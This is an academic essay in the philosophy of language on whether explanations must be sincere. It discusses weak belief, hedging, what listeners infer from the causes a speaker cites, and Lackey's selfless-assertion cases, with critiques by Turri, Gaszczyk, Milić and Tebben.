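Mandelkern and Dorst accept that people should say only what they believe, but they argue that belief is weak. They build on work by John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre, who held that belief is weak but assertion is not. In one of their examples, Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that his friend John will bring Indian food for dinner, with the rest divided among three other cuisines. If someone asks Liam what John will bring, he can say "He'll bring Indian". In another, Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery, and 1,500 colleagues have one each. If someone asks who will win, a person can answer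 "It'll be Claire", although her chance is only 25%.

They also point to how people respond to such statements. "Are you sure?" is a normal reply to Liam, but "Do you think that?" is strange, presumably because everyone already takes him to think it. Someone who has heard only Liam's answer can report that Liam thinks John will bring Indian food, but not that Liam is sure of it.

On their account, to believe something is to have it as part of one's best guess at a question. A good guess balances accuracy against informativeness. To illustrate with the doctor, suppose that a false answer is worth nothing, while a true one is worth 1, multiplied by some number *k* for each rival cause it rules out. The expected values of her possible answers are:

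- "It's one of the three": 1
- "It's your thyroid or anaemia": 0.75 × *k*
- "It's your thyroid": 0.40 × *k*²

Naming the thyroid is best if *k* is above 1.875. Between about 1.33 and 1.875 she should name two causes, and below about 1.33 she should say only that it is one of the three. Mandelkern and Dorst do not use this scoring rule here, but they say the right balance depends on the context. A witness under oath should not say whatever she happens to think. A doctor about to prescribe a drug should likewise care more about accuracy than one speculating with a colleague.

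This account makes belief depend on the question. If the patient asks "What is making me tired?", the doctor's best guess may be the thyroid. If the patient asks "Is it my thyroid?", the best guess is "no", which has a probability of 0.60. This also explains why Kermit seems to lie at 0.25 and the person who names Claire does not. "No" is the better guess about the cookies, while nobody has a better chance than Claire. But B_i α does not include a question, so under weak belief the formal definition does not settle the doctor's case.

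Clarke disputes the evidence that belief is weak. He argues that people who say "I think it's raining, but I'm not sure" are often softening a claim about the weather rather than reporting a belief. He adds that even if "think" and "believe" are weak words, English has other ordinary expressions for belief that are not. Like Mandelkern and Dorst, he thinks belief and assertion have the same standard, but he sets it high. On his view, the doctor with 0.40 confidence has a favourite hypothesis but does not believe it.

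Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that a speaker must act as if she were absolutely certain at the moment of asserting something, even if she admits her doubts in the next sentence. So if the doctor stops after "it's your thyroid", a patient who does not know how confident the doctor must be to say so cannot tell whether her confidence is 0.40 or 0.99. Weak belief may well describe how people talk about dinner and lotteries, but it is a poor standard for an explanation that the listener will act on and cannot check.

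### What "probably because" requires

The doctor can avoid the dispute by saying how sure she is. Marsili compares the degree of belief that a speaker has with the degree that her words express. He assigns about 0.75 to "probably" and 0.5 to "perhaps", though he uses the figures only to put the words in order. If the doctor hedges, she no longer has to believe outright that the thyroid is the cause, but she still has to believe something:

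| The doctor says | What she must believe | Does she believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| "It's your thyroid." | The thyroid is the cause | Only if a best guess is enough for belief |
| "It's probably your thyroid." | The thyroid is more likely than not to be the cause | No: its probability is 0.40 |
| "It's probably your thyroid or anaemia." | The cause is more likely than not to be one of these two | Yes: the probability is 0.75 |
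| "The likeliest cause is your thyroid." | The thyroid is more likely than either of the others | Yes |
| "It may be your thyroid." | She cannot rule out the thyroid | Yes |

"Probably" is therefore too strong for the doctor. "Most likely" is risky too, because the patient may hear "more likely than not" when the doctor means "more likely than anything else". The table also shows an odd result of the weak view: it can allow the doctor to say "it's your thyroid" with 0.40 confidence, even though "it's *probably* your thyroid" would be insincere.

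It also matters which part of the claim the explainer hedges. Someone who says "because" claims both that the stated cause is real and that it produced the effect. The doctor's probability for the whole claim is her probability that the thyroid is underactive, multiplied by her probability that it is causing the tiredness, given that it is underactive. If a blood test has shown that the thyroid is underactive, she can say "your thyroid is underactive, and that may be why you're tired". Saying "your thyroid may be underactive, and that would be why you're tired" would express doubt about the diagnosis instead of the causal link.

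An explainer who hedges also can't expect the listener to conclude as much. If Bob thinks the floor is dry and Mary tells him that it may have rained, he has no reason to become convinced that the floor is wet, but he may stop being sure that it is dry. Shvo and colleagues define a weaker kind of explanation that requires only that the listener no longer believes ¬β after revising by α. Their definition assumes that the listener fully accepts α, but it fits hedged explanations too.

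Hedges can be insincere. A doctor who is 95% sure of a grave diagnosis might say "perhaps" to spare her patient. Marsili thinks that people judge such understatement more leniently than overstatement of the same size, because the speaker commits herself to less. He classes an insincere "perhaps" as misleading rather than as a lie. *Gradual Lies* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes that lying comes in degrees, measured by the strength of the assertion minus the strength of the belief. By this measure, a doctor who is 40% confident in a thyroid diagnosis lies more if she says "it's definitely your thyroid" than if she says "I think it's your thyroid." But if the measure is simple subtraction, the doctor who says "perhaps" gets a negative score, lower than the zero a fully honest speaker would get.

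### The appeal of simple explanations

Listeners' preferences give explainers a reason to overstate. Miller's survey describes experiments in which the psychologist Tania Lombrozo told people about a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from two. When people weren't told how common the diseases were, they chose the single disease. Figures showing that the pair was more probable weakened this preference, but people chose the pair only when it was much more probable.

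Suppose one person in ten has each of two common conditions, independently of the other, and one in a thousand has a rare disease that produces the symptoms of both. The two common conditions occur together in one person in a hundred, so this combination is ten times as probable as the rare disease. If there are no other possibilities, a doctor whose patient has all the symptoms should give the rare disease a probability of about 0.09. The patient may still find the rare disease a more satisfying explanation. If the doctor names it without a hedge, she is insincere by every standard above, including the weak one, because it is not her best guess.

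An explainer can simplify without overstating. The householder who mentions only two of his five causes makes a claim with a probability of 0.81 instead of 0.59. Simplifying becomes a problem when a single neat cause replaces a more probable combination. Lombrozo found that people favoured the simple explanation less when she told them the probability of having both diseases together, rather than the probability of each. So a doctor who thinks the patient has both conditions can make that explanation easier to accept by stating how probable the combination is.

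## What the listener loses when the stated cause is not believed

Mary's story about Tom may satisfy Bob as much as an honest answer would, unless he learns the truth. So a rule against giving causes one doesn't believe needs a justification other than the listener's satisfaction. Several are available, but not all of them support a rule about what the speaker believes.

### Acting on the stated cause

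People often ask why something happened to decide what to do about it. Suppose Bob has seen the hole but isn't sure that it goes through the roof. If he hears that the rain came in, he has the roof mended that day. If he hears that Tom poured the water, he believes the same thing about the floor, but he blames Tom and leaves the roof alone.

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, use their model of a helpful speaker to define how good an explanation is:

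> Goodness = the listener's expected payoff after the explanation − the expected payoff without it

The goodness of an explanation is the listener's payoff after hearing it minus the payoff without it. Both are calculated for the listener's actual situation, so a negative result means that the speaker should have kept quiet. Suppose the hole does leak, mending it costs Bob 20, and leaving it costs him 100 in damage. From the puddle alone, he thinks there is a 50% chance of a leak, so he would expect to lose 50 by doing nothing and would mend the hole for 20. After Mary's story about Tom, he puts the chance at 5%. He now expects to lose only 5 by leaving the hole, so he leaves it and loses 100. The goodness of her explanation is −100 − (−20) = −80.

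If Bob had initially put the chance at 10%, he would have left the hole alone anyway. Mary's lie would then have had a goodness of 0, but the truth would have been worth 80 to him.

An example from Harding and colleagues shows why the causal link matters. A thatched house burns down during a drought, and a neighbour with a thatched roof asks why. He knows about both the thatch and the drought, but not whether either causes fires. If the fire needed both, naming the thatch would rule out as many possibilities as naming the drought. But the thatch is the more useful answer, because only it bears on whether he should replace his own roof.

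Explainers seem to choose causes with the listener's decisions in mind. In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024) varied what a listener wanted and could do across twelve conditions, and found that people liked explanations that pointed to the best intervention. A listener therefore has some reason to treat the stated cause as the thing to change.

Blame works similarly. In another of Harding and colleagues' examples, a man finds his milk nearly gone and knows that at least one of two flatmates took it. Confronting only the guilty one is worth 1 to him, and confronting only the innocent one is worth −1. If he believed a third flatmate who named the innocent one, and confronted only that person, he would do worse than if he had let the matter drop. The accused flatmate would lose something too, as Tom does when Bob blames him.

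But all these losses come from false explanations, whether or not the explainer believes them. Bob loses the same 80 if Mary saw Tom with a bucket and sincerely blames him. If she instead covers for Tom by saying that it rained, she saves the roof by accident. This first reason therefore supports giving true causes. It supports sincerity only indirectly, because explainers can aim at the truth only through their beliefs. The issue doesn't arise in Harding and colleagues' model, whose speaker always knows the facts, though they note that future work could drop this assumption.

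### What listeners read into the choice of cause

Listeners also learn things the explainer never says. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, give the example of Suzy, who had to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. She knew one subject well and the other badly. If she says "I got into med school because I passed anatomy", a listener will probably guess that anatomy was the one she expected to fail.

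The guess is reasonable because people follow a pattern in choosing which cause to name. When an outcome needed both of two causes, they tend to name the abnormal one, the one that was improbable or broke a rule. When either cause would have been enough, they more often name the normal one. Kirfel and colleagues tested whether listeners can use this pattern to infer what happened from the cause a speaker names.

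Their first experiment had 154 participants after exclusions. Some watched animations of two billiard balls that each had to get past a barrier to reach a third ball and knock it through a gate. One barrier let a ball through 80% of the time and the other 20%. Others watched two employees set off a motion detector in their office on a day when their boss had told one of them to stay away. In some versions the outcome required both balls or both employees, and in others one was enough. Both causes always occurred, and participants chose which one to cite. They then learned which cause a fictional participant called Ben had cited in a similar scene, and judged whether that cause was the normal or the abnormal one.

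When the outcome needed both causes, 89% of participants cited the abnormal one themselves, compared with 32% when one cause was enough. Their judgements about Ben averaged 85 when the outcome needed both causes and 41 when it needed only one, on a scale from 0 (definitely normal) to 100 (definitely abnormal).

In the second experiment, 143 participants knew which cause was abnormal and had to infer whether the outcome had needed both. On a scale where 100 meant that it definitely had, they averaged 74 if Ben had cited the abnormal cause and 27 if he had cited the normal one. This is close to what probability theory recommends. Participants themselves chose the abnormal cause 87% of the time when both were necessary and 33% of the time when one was enough. If the two arrangements are equally likely beforehand, the probability that both causes were necessary, given that Ben cited the abnormal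 one, is

> (0.87 × 0.5) / (0.87 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) ≈ 0.725

Participants whose own choices followed the usual pattern also drew the strongest conclusions from Ben's. Their average ratings differed by 59 points between the two kinds of explanation, compared with about 31 for people who had cited either the abnormal cause or the normal cause both times. Listeners apparently interpret an explanation by considering what they would have said themselves.

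Kirfel and colleagues point out that if everyone's preferences were reversed, listeners could learn just as much. Listeners only need explainers to choose causes by a shared rule that depends on the situation. If Ben had cited whichever ball his employer liked to hear about, the figures 0.87 and 0.33 would be replaced by two equal numbers, and the correct answer would be 0.5. A listener who didn't know how Ben chose would still arrive at 0.725.

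Listeners also learn from the causes an explainer leaves out. Harding and colleagues describe a man who arrives late to meet two friends and finds one of them, Charlie, cross with him. He knows his lateness is one cause, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday the week before and wonders whether to apologise for that too. The other friend has time to name only one cause, and says Charlie is cross because the man was late. He already knew this, but he can conclude that the birthday didn't matter, because she would have mentioned it if it had. If it did matter and she left it out for reasons of her own, he will apologise only for being late.

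Ben and this friend can both say only what they believe, since both balls were causes and so was the lateness. Mary also says only what she believes if she tells Bob just that it rained, although she thinks most of the water came from Tom's bucket. Bob will conclude that nobody spilled anything. So this second reason supports a stricter rule than subjective truthfulness, one that would also cover why the explainer chose one cause over another.

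Listeners can even give an explainer credit for things they don't understand. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants, in which jargon made explanations harder to understand but more satisfying. Participants assumed that the jargon filled gaps in the explanation. An explainer who doesn't know how to fill a gap can benefit from the same assumption.

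### When an explanation is evidence

Suppose Bob thinks there is a 0.2 chance that rain caused the puddle, and Mary tells him that it did. How far he should move depends on how likely she was to say this if it was true and if it was false. If she would name the rain with probability 0.9 when it was the cause and 0.1 when it was not, the new probability is

> (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

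Now suppose that Mary says whatever she expects Bob to accept. She would then name the rain with the same probability, *q*, whether or not it was the cause:

> (0.2 × *q*) / (0.2 × *q* + 0.8 × *q*) = 0.2

Her explanation gives Bob no evidence, even if it happens to be true. What he finds easy to believe depends on what he already knows, and he has already used that to arrive at 0.2. This holds even if true stories are usually easier to believe, so that an explainer who aims to persuade often ends up telling the truth.

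Even occasional insincerity does a lot of damage. Suppose that Mary believes the rain was the cause with probability 0.9 if it was and 0.1 if it wasn't. Some of the time she says what she believes, and the rest of the time she blames the rain regardless. If Bob knows the proportions but can't tell which kind of answer he is getting, he should respond as follows:

| How often Mary says what she believes | Bob's probability after she blames the rain |
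|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 90% of the time | 0.54 |
| 80% of the time | 0.45 |
| Half the time | 0.30 |
| Never | 0.20 |

Bob has to treat Mary's honest and dishonest explanations alike, so the honest ones lose as much of their value to him as the dishonest ones. Her beliefs are equally accurate in every row, so this loss comes from insincerity itself, unlike the harm from leaving the roof unrepaired.

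The calculation leaves out anything that Bob can check. If Mary adds that the puddle is directly under the hole, he can go and look, and it doesn't matter whether she believes it. Real explanations usually combine claims that listeners have to take on trust with material they can judge for themselves. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, studied how the two interact.

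Most of their five experiments used short dialogues. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that the Black Death ended mostly through quarantines. For half of the participants the conversation stopped there. For the others, Jimmy asked "How so?" and Dave explained that people kept away from infected individuals, rats and fleas. In the largest experiment, with 959 participants, Tešić and Hahn also varied who was speaking. Dave was either a senior researcher at an institute for global health or a high school student working on a project. Averaged over five such topics, participants' confidence in the claim, out of 100, was:

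| | Claim only | Claim with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | 49 | 60.25 |
| **Expert** | 64.8 | 70 |

Participants took the source into account, as they should according to the calculation. But an explanation added about twice as much credibility to a novice's claim as to an expert's, and made the novice's claim nearly as credible as an expert's claim with no explanation.

Explaining also made the speaker seem more reliable. In an experiment with 52 participants, the average reliability rating was 45 without an explanation and 58 with one. Tešić and Hahn suspected that participants might be copying their confidence ratings, so they asked each of another 121 participants for only one of the two ratings. The reliability rating still rose, from 53 to 63. This is a problem for the listener because an explainer can seem more reliable just by supplying a plausible mechanism. If the effect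 extends to insincere explainers, those with the fewest credentials have the most to gain from it.

The experiments don't show whether it carries over. Tešić and Hahn varied expertise but not sincerity, and used only explanations that people had rated as good in earlier research. Participants had no reason to think that Dave disbelieved what he said.

### Effects on the explainer

An insincere explanation might also change the mind of the person who gives it. *Does the process of explaining affect one's beliefs?* (Handley-Miner and Young, 2024) reports three studies with a total of 476 participants. In the first, people read 30 headlines about scientific findings and, for each one, either wrote an explanation of the finding, wrote down any thoughts about it, or retyped the headline. They then rated how likely the headline was to be true. The second study added baseline ratings from a week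 earlier, and the third added a condition in which people only read the headline. In all three, people thought a claim more likely to be true after trying to explain it than after any of the other tasks.

These ratings measured belief in the explanandum (what is being explained), but the argument against insincerity depends on an effect on belief in the explanans (the stated cause). Mary can see that the floor is wet, so explaining it can hardly make her more convinced of that. But if Bob asks why Tom would pour water on the floor, Mary has to explain the stated cause too, and she might say that he was trying to mop up after his trip. Handley-Miner and Young's results suggest that inventing this explanation could make her slightly more inclined to think that Tom really poured the water.

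The effect is probably weak for someone who heard the rain. Tešić and Hahn cite earlier work suggesting that explanations have little influence on people who already hold a strong opinion. The explainer most at risk is one with no view, who names a cause just to have something to say and then defends it. She may come to believe it without learning anything new. Her later explanations would count as sincere, but Bob should still stay at 0.2, because she would have come to believe the cause whether or not it was true.

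### Is reliability enough?

This last case suggests an objection to the whole rule. The calculation contains two numbers, 0.9 and 0.1, and neither measures belief. If an explainer names the right cause often enough, whether she believes it seems to make no difference to the listener. For example, a teacher who reliably explains a theory she rejects would do her students no harm.

The objection is correct for a single explanation from a source whose record the listener knows. Bob should move to 0.69 whether the figures describe Mary's convictions or a reference book she reads aloud without believing it.

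But the listener rarely has those figures. To trust an explainer, he needs some idea of how her words depend on the facts. He ordinarily assumes that she says what she believes, and he can estimate how good her beliefs are from what she was in a position to see or learn. If she doesn't believe what she says, he can trust her words only if they depend on the facts in some other way that he knows about. Suppose an explainer always says the opposite of what she thinks, and so names the rain with probability 0.1 when it was the cause and 0.9 when it wasn't. Her answers carry as much information as they would if she were honest. But when she names the rain, a listener who knows her habit lowers his probability that it was the cause from 0.2 to about 0.03, while one who thinks she is honest raises it to 0.69.

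Listeners also ask follow-up questions, which a speaker may answer badly if she doesn't believe her own explanation. Take the Mary who thinks that Tom spilled his bucket but tells Bob that it rained. Her answer is true, and she might be lucky in this way every time. Suppose Bob then asks whether they should put a bucket under the hole tonight. Mary believes that last night was dry and doesn't know that the hole leaks. If she answers from her own beliefs, she may tell him not to bother. If she answers to fit her story, she has to work out what would follow from something she doesn't believe. An explainer can do this well if she knows the subject thoroughly, as the teacher does. But even if Mary always names the true cause, that doesn't assure Bob that her answers to follow-up questions will be right.

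So an explainer's reliability can replace her belief in the cause she states, if she is also reliable on the listener's next questions and he knows where her reliability comes from. If she meets both conditions, her insincerity does not harm what he learns. Whether she does anything else wrong depends on what she owes him.

### Owing an honest answer and answering for it

When Bob asks Mary about the floor, he relies on her to tell him what she thinks, and she knows it. This arguably gives her a duty to him, which she breaks by covering for Tom, even though Bob ends up with a true belief. Bob can release her from the duty, for instance by asking her to make up a story to amuse the neighbours. The duty also doesn't depend on whether anyone could hold her accountable. If a train stops between stations and a passenger asks a stranger why, the stranger shouldn't invent a reason, even though they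 will never meet again.

Being able to hold explainers to their reasons is valuable mostly when they explain their own decisions. Suppose a landlord turns down an applicant and tells her that her income is too low. If that is why he refused, she can show him a payslip he overlooked or offer a guarantor, and he should reconsider. If he then accepts somebody who earns less, other people can ask him what the difference was. These benefits exist even if he had no duty to give a reason.

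If he really refused the applicant because she has children, the payslip will not change his decision, and he will find another objection. Yet her income may well be low, and if he sincerely thinks so, he satisfies the conjunct B_i α, which requires only that he believe the stated fact. The applicant can hold him to his answer only if he also believes that her income is *why* he refused her, as the causal conjunct in the stronger definition requires.

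## Correct explanations given by someone who does not believe them

A teacher can explain a theory well while rejecting it. In *Norms of Assertion*, Lackey (2007) describes Stella, a fourth-grade teacher and devout Christian who has believed since early childhood that God created humans and that the theory of evolution is false. She recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and readily admits that her belief rests on faith. But she thinks a teacher should present what the evidence best supports and should not impose her religion on her pupils, so she tells them that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*.

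Lackey calls this a selfless assertion. It meets three conditions:

1. For reasons that have nothing to do with evidence, the speaker does not believe the claim.
2. She is aware that all the available evidence supports it very well.
3. She makes the claim because of that support, without believing it.

The Mary who covers for Tom also says something true that she doesn't believe when she says that it rained. But she isn't being selfless, because she thinks the evidence points to Tom and is speaking to keep the peace. A teacher who taught evolution only to keep her job would not be selfless either, because the evidence would not be her reason for teaching it.

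Another of Lackey's examples is Sebastian, a paediatrician who has studied childhood vaccines. His daughter was diagnosed with autism shortly after a vaccination, and in his grief he began to doubt what he knew. He realises where the doubt comes from, so when a baby's parents ask him about the rumours, he tells them that vaccines have no connection with autism. Lackey says that Sebastian has suspended judgement, while Stella thinks her claim is false. So Stella breaks Grice's rule against saying what one believes to be false, while Sebastian breaks only Miller's stricter version.

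Lackey's Stella states a single fact. In *Helping Others to Understand*, Gaszczyk (2023) makes her an expert who spends a semester teaching evolution, step by step, to biology students, who come to understand it. A colleague, Jane, says exactly the same things but believes them, so only Stella's explanation is selfless.

Suppose a student asks Stella why humans and chimpanzees have such similar skeletons, and she answers that they descend from a common ancestor. She expects this to explain the similarity to the student, so B_Stella Expl(student, ancestor, similar) holds. But she does not believe in the common ancestor herself, so B_Stella ancestor does not hold. Mary's lie about Tom has the same pattern, so the definition counts both Stella, a conscientious teacher, and Mary, a liar, as not subjectively truthful.

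### Evidence in place of belief

Lackey used these cases to argue against the rule that one may assert something only if one knows it. If knowledge requires belief, Stella doesn't know that humans evolved, yet she seems to deserve no criticism for saying that they did. Lackey proposed the Reasonable to Believe Norm instead: one should assert something only if it is reasonable for one to believe it, and at least partly because it is reasonable to believe.

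Lackey's norm requires something like the evidence Grice asks for but not belief, while subjective truthfulness requires belief but not evidence. Stella therefore follows Lackey's norm without being subjectively truthful. When Mary blames Tom after one glimpse of a bucket, she is subjectively truthful but may well break Lackey's norm.

If the norm lets Stella say that humans evolved, and she may also admit that she doesn't believe it, she should be able to say both at once: "Humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but I don't believe it." That sounds absurd, and Lackey answers that such a remark would mislead or confuse its audience, adding a separate rule against misleading people. Milić objects in *Against selfless assertions* (2017) that misleading remarks don't usually sound absurd. In one of Lackey's own examples, a woman says that her friend Nina went to the bar after a tennis match. Everyone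 knows that Nina tends to do this only when she loses, but this time she won, so the remark is misleading even though it doesn't sound odd.

### Three norms of explanation

Lackey's norm covers assertions of every kind. Other philosophers have looked for a norm specific to explaining, which would work like a rule of a game. Someone who broke it would still be explaining, but improperly.

Turri, in *Understanding and the Norm of Explanation*, proposes that an explanation should express the explainer's understanding. His evidence comes from conversation. People can request an explanation by asking "Do you understand why the fire started?" and decline to give one by saying they don't understand it themselves. If someone offers to explain the fire, a listener can say she is glad somebody understands it. A hostile listener can say "But you don't understand why it happened", which is more aggressive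 than asking whether the explainer understands. An explainer accused of being in no position to explain can defend himself by truthfully saying he understands. It sounds absurd to offer an explanation of the fire while admitting that one doesn't understand it.

Turri also derives his norm from the knowledge rule, which says that one should assert only what one knows. He argues that an explanation consists of assertions that answer a question such as "why?" or "how?", and that understanding why something happened means knowing the answer to that question. So a person who blames a fire on a short circuit should know that the short circuit caused it.

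If knowledge requires belief, Stella's explanation is improper by this norm. She could say "I understand evolution, but I don't believe it" without absurdity, but she would mean that she understands the theory. Turri's norm requires her to understand why the skeletons are similar, and she thinks the theory gives the wrong reason. However, Turri says the evidence may support only a strong tendency with exceptions, and Stella could be one of them.

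The philosopher Peter Achinstein defined explaining as saying something with the intention of making a thing understandable. Gaszczyk turns this into a norm that one should explain something only if one intends what one says to produce understanding of it. He thinks that Stella meets this norm, since she wants her students to understand. He adds in a note that Achinstein also required explainers to understand the matter themselves, so Stella fares no better under Achinstein's full view than under Turri's.

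Even the simpler norm is harder for Stella to meet than Gaszczyk suggests. Achinstein took understanding to be a kind of knowledge, and nobody can know something false. Stella thinks the common ancestor never existed, so she would have to intend to give her students knowledge that she thinks nobody can have. Sebastian, who has suspended judgement, can at least hope he is passing on knowledge.

Gaszczyk's own norm is that one should explain something only if what one says puts the audience in a position to understand it. He does not require this understanding to be knowledge, or even entirely true, so teachers may simplify. Stella meets the norm because she has mastered the theory and her students are ready for it. Jane would break it, despite believing every word, if she badly misjudged what the students already knew. Stella would also break it if she taught creationism, even though she believes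 it, because that would not help her students understand evolution.

In *From objections to KNA to a case for a hearer-centered norm*, Ferreira Filho (2025) also starts from Stella and reaches a similar view about assertion. He argues that defenders of the knowledge rule confuse what we demand of a speaker with what we demand of an assertion.

The norms disagree about Mary as well as Stella:

| | Stella explains evolution | Mary thinks Tom spilled water, but says that it rained (true) | Mary saw Tom's bucket and blames him (false) |
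|---|---|---|---|
| **Subjective truthfulness** | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| **Lackey** | Passes | Fails | Depends on how good her evidence is |
| **Turri** | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| **Achinstein, as Gaszczyk restates him** | Passes, according to Gaszczyk | Fails | Passes |
| **Gaszczyk** | Passes | Seems to pass | Fails |

Gaszczyk's norm gives a strange result for the Mary who covers for Tom. Her answer leaves Bob as well placed to understand the puddle as if she had been honest, so a norm based only on the listener's position gives no obvious grounds for faulting her. Gaszczyk could reply that one can blame Mary on other grounds, since he allows that an explanation can be proper as an explanation but morally wrong. Lackey's norm does better here because it also depends on why the speaker said what she did.

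### Proper but insincere

Gaszczyk thinks Stella is insincere. People who explain something present themselves as understanding it, just as people who assert something present themselves as believing or knowing it. Stella presents herself as understanding human origins through evolution, but she rejects that account. Gaszczyk still considers her explanation proper because of what it does for her students.

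She may even be lying. She is lying by Marsili's test, because she is more confident that her statement is false than that it is true. Gaszczyk notes that most recent definitions of lying give the same result, because they require only an insincere assertion and no intention to deceive. Lackey thinks this counts against those definitions, and *Selfless assertions* (2018), Lackey's handbook chapter, uses such cases to argue that lying must involve deception.

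Stella isn't trying to deceive her students about where humans came from, but they end up with a false belief about what she thinks. How much this matters depends on what they wanted from her. Bob wants Mary's own view of the floor, whereas students take a biology course to learn biology, and few would feel that Stella owed them her religious views. But if a student asked whether she personally believed in evolution, she would owe an honest answer, and saying "yes" would be an ordinary lie.

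### The unspoken hedge

Milić denies that Stella says anything she disbelieves. On his view, speakers assert only what they would have to defend if someone challenged them. A teacher whose pupil objected to evolution would only have to show that the evidence supports it. So Stella is really asserting that, *according to the best available evidence*, modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, which she both believes and knows.

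Milić also suggests that Stella may be "presenting" what she says rather than asserting it, which would commit her only to its being true according to the science she teaches. On either account she is sincere and obeys the knowledge rule. Milić does not think that every statement has an unspoken hedge. If someone misled by a stopped watch says it is six o'clock, he has to take it back, even though it was six o'clock according to his watch.

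Gaszczyk objects that in an open discussion Stella might give her own judgement on a disputed point in evolutionary biology, and nothing would show where the silent hedge stopped. He also finds it unclear which hedge she has in mind, since it could be "according to the theory", "according to the textbook" or "according to the best scientific evidence". He doubts that it could be Milić's "best available evidence", because Stella does not put science first. That reason is hard to reconcile with Lackey's story, in which Stella admits that the evidence is against her.

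His best objection is that the students hear no hedge, so they naturally take Stella to believe what she says. If she lectured at a creationist conference, she would state creationism without a hedge but say "according to the theory of evolution" aloud when she described evolution, because her listeners would otherwise think evolution was her own view.

Gaszczyk (2019), in *Are Selfless Assertions Hedged?*, adds that some selfless speakers have no professional role to explain the hedge. In another of Lackey's cases, Martin, who grew up among racists, serves on the jury in a black man's trial. He sees that the evidence clears the defendant but can't stop feeling that the man is guilty, and he suspects his own racism is the cause. After leaving the courthouse, he tells a friend that the man didn't do it. Milić replies that Martin is either lying or merely reporting what the court found. This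 saves the theory, but it seems harsh to call Martin a liar for refusing to pass on a prejudice.

Stella could also hedge aloud. Gaszczyk agrees that this would be sincere, but he thinks hedging every sentence would distract her students and make them less willing to accept what she says. She could avoid most of the distraction by saying once, at the start of the course, that she will present what biologists have concluded.

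A hedge, spoken or unspoken, creates another problem for an explanation. The student wanted to know why the skeletons are similar. If Stella means "according to the best evidence, they share an ancestor", she believes what she says, and a student who trusts biologists will conclude that the two species do share an ancestor. That is enough to satisfy Shvo and colleagues' definition. But the state of the evidence did not make the skeletons similar, so the hedged answer fails the stronger definition, which requires her to believe that what she states is a cause. Milić's proposal can allow Stella to sincerely report an explanation, but not to sincerely give it as her own.

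### Knowing without believing

In *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, Tebben accepts that Stella speaks properly without believing what she says, but argues that she knows it anyway. In his view, knowledge requires a commitment to the truth of a claim, and a commitment is not a state of mind. Someone who buys a shirt with a credit card is committed to paying the bill, however she feels about it. Likewise, someone who asserts a claim is obliged to reason and act as though it were true. Stella takes on this obligation when she speaks to her class. Since her claim is true and she has good evidence for it, she knows it.

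One might object that this knowledge comes too late, since Stella may gain it only by speaking. Tebben replies that the rule should forbid only asserting something one doesn't know at the time of speaking. A general who tells a private "you are now Lieutenant Smith" doesn't know this beforehand either, because it isn't yet true, but he says nothing improper.

Tebben's argument that knowledge does not require belief depends on eliminative materialism, the theory that there are no psychological states such as beliefs. He argues that if this theory were true, scientists could discover this and would then know something without believing anything. A defender of the usual view can reply that if there were no beliefs, there would be no knowledge either, and the scientists would have to describe their discovery in some other way.

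If Tebben is right, Stella also meets Turri's norm, since she knows why the skeletons are similar. But she is still not subjectively truthful, because B_i α requires belief. Replacing belief with commitment in that formula would make it useless as a test of sincerity, because every liar would pass. Tebben imagines a man, Leroy, who studies the evidence, finds that it shows a claim to be false, and asserts the claim anyway. Leroy, like Stella, is committed to what he asserts, but he lacks justification for it.

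### Do people think that Stella believes it?

Turri defends the knowledge rule differently, by arguing that people don't see selfless speakers as Lackey does. Turri's *Selfless Assertions* (2015) reports four online experiments with American participants, who read Sebastian's or Stella's story and rated statements about it on a six-point scale. In the first three, Turri left out Lackey's remark that the speaker neither believes nor knows the claim, to see how people would naturally interpret the story. Each participant in these experiments rated one statement about the speaker's state of mind, such as "At least on some level, Sebastian believes that there is no connection", and then whether he should tell the parents so.

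| Story and question | Participants | Agreed about the state of mind | Agreed that the speaker should say it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian believes or knows it "at least on some level" | 99 | 89% | 84% |
| The same, without "at least on some level" | 51 | 73% | 67% |
| Stella believes, knows or recognises it "at least on some level" | 150 | 81% | 87% |
| Sebastian, in a story which states that he does not believe it | 50 | 80% (believes), 74% (knows) | 76% |

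In the last experiment, participants rated all three statements with the story still on the screen. Most agreed that Sebastian believed, on some level, something that he did not believe according to the story. Turri concludes that people see these speakers as believing and knowing what they assert, so the cases don't count against the knowledge rule. He points out that people treat assertion as strong evidence of belief, and that even very young children assume others believe what they say. He thinks a philosopher can't stop readers from assuming this by stipulating that a speaker lacks the belief.

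Tebben answers that Lackey's argument is about a speaker who lacks the belief, however unusual such a person may be. Participants who thought Sebastian believed his claim were judging a different case. To refute Lackey, an experimenter would have to find people who accept that the speaker lacks the belief but still say he should not make the claim.

Gaszczyk, in *A Critique of Turri's Experimental Research on Selfless Assertions* (2019), complains that nobody can tell what participants meant by believing something "on some level". He also notes that Stella's story describes her as a creationist, so participants who said she believed in evolution seem to have attributed contradictory beliefs to her. Turri never asked them whether she also believed in creationism. Gaszczyk suggests asking this, and whether she could tell her husband at home that humans did not evolve.

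Gaszczyk also predicts that only slightly more than half of participants would say that Sebastian knows what he claims if Turri dropped "at least on some level" from the question. But Turri did ask some participants the question without that phrase in the second experiment. Their average rating was 4.28 out of 6, about the same as the 4.12 for belief, so the phrase does not seem to affect ratings of knowledge more than ratings of belief.

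When participants judged whether Stella should tell schoolchildren that humans evolved, they may have been thinking of what teachers owe children, which doesn't settle whether her statement was proper as an assertion. In all, 82% thought it would be morally bad not to tell them, and the worse they thought this was, the more strongly they agreed that she should say it (a correlation of −0.62, negative because lower ratings meant morally worse).

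The experiments are better evidence about listeners than about Stella. If people attribute a belief to a speaker even after reading that he lacks it, Stella's students will almost certainly assume that she believes in evolution. This supports Gaszczyk's point that the audience hears no hedge.

### Is sincerity required for a proper explanation?

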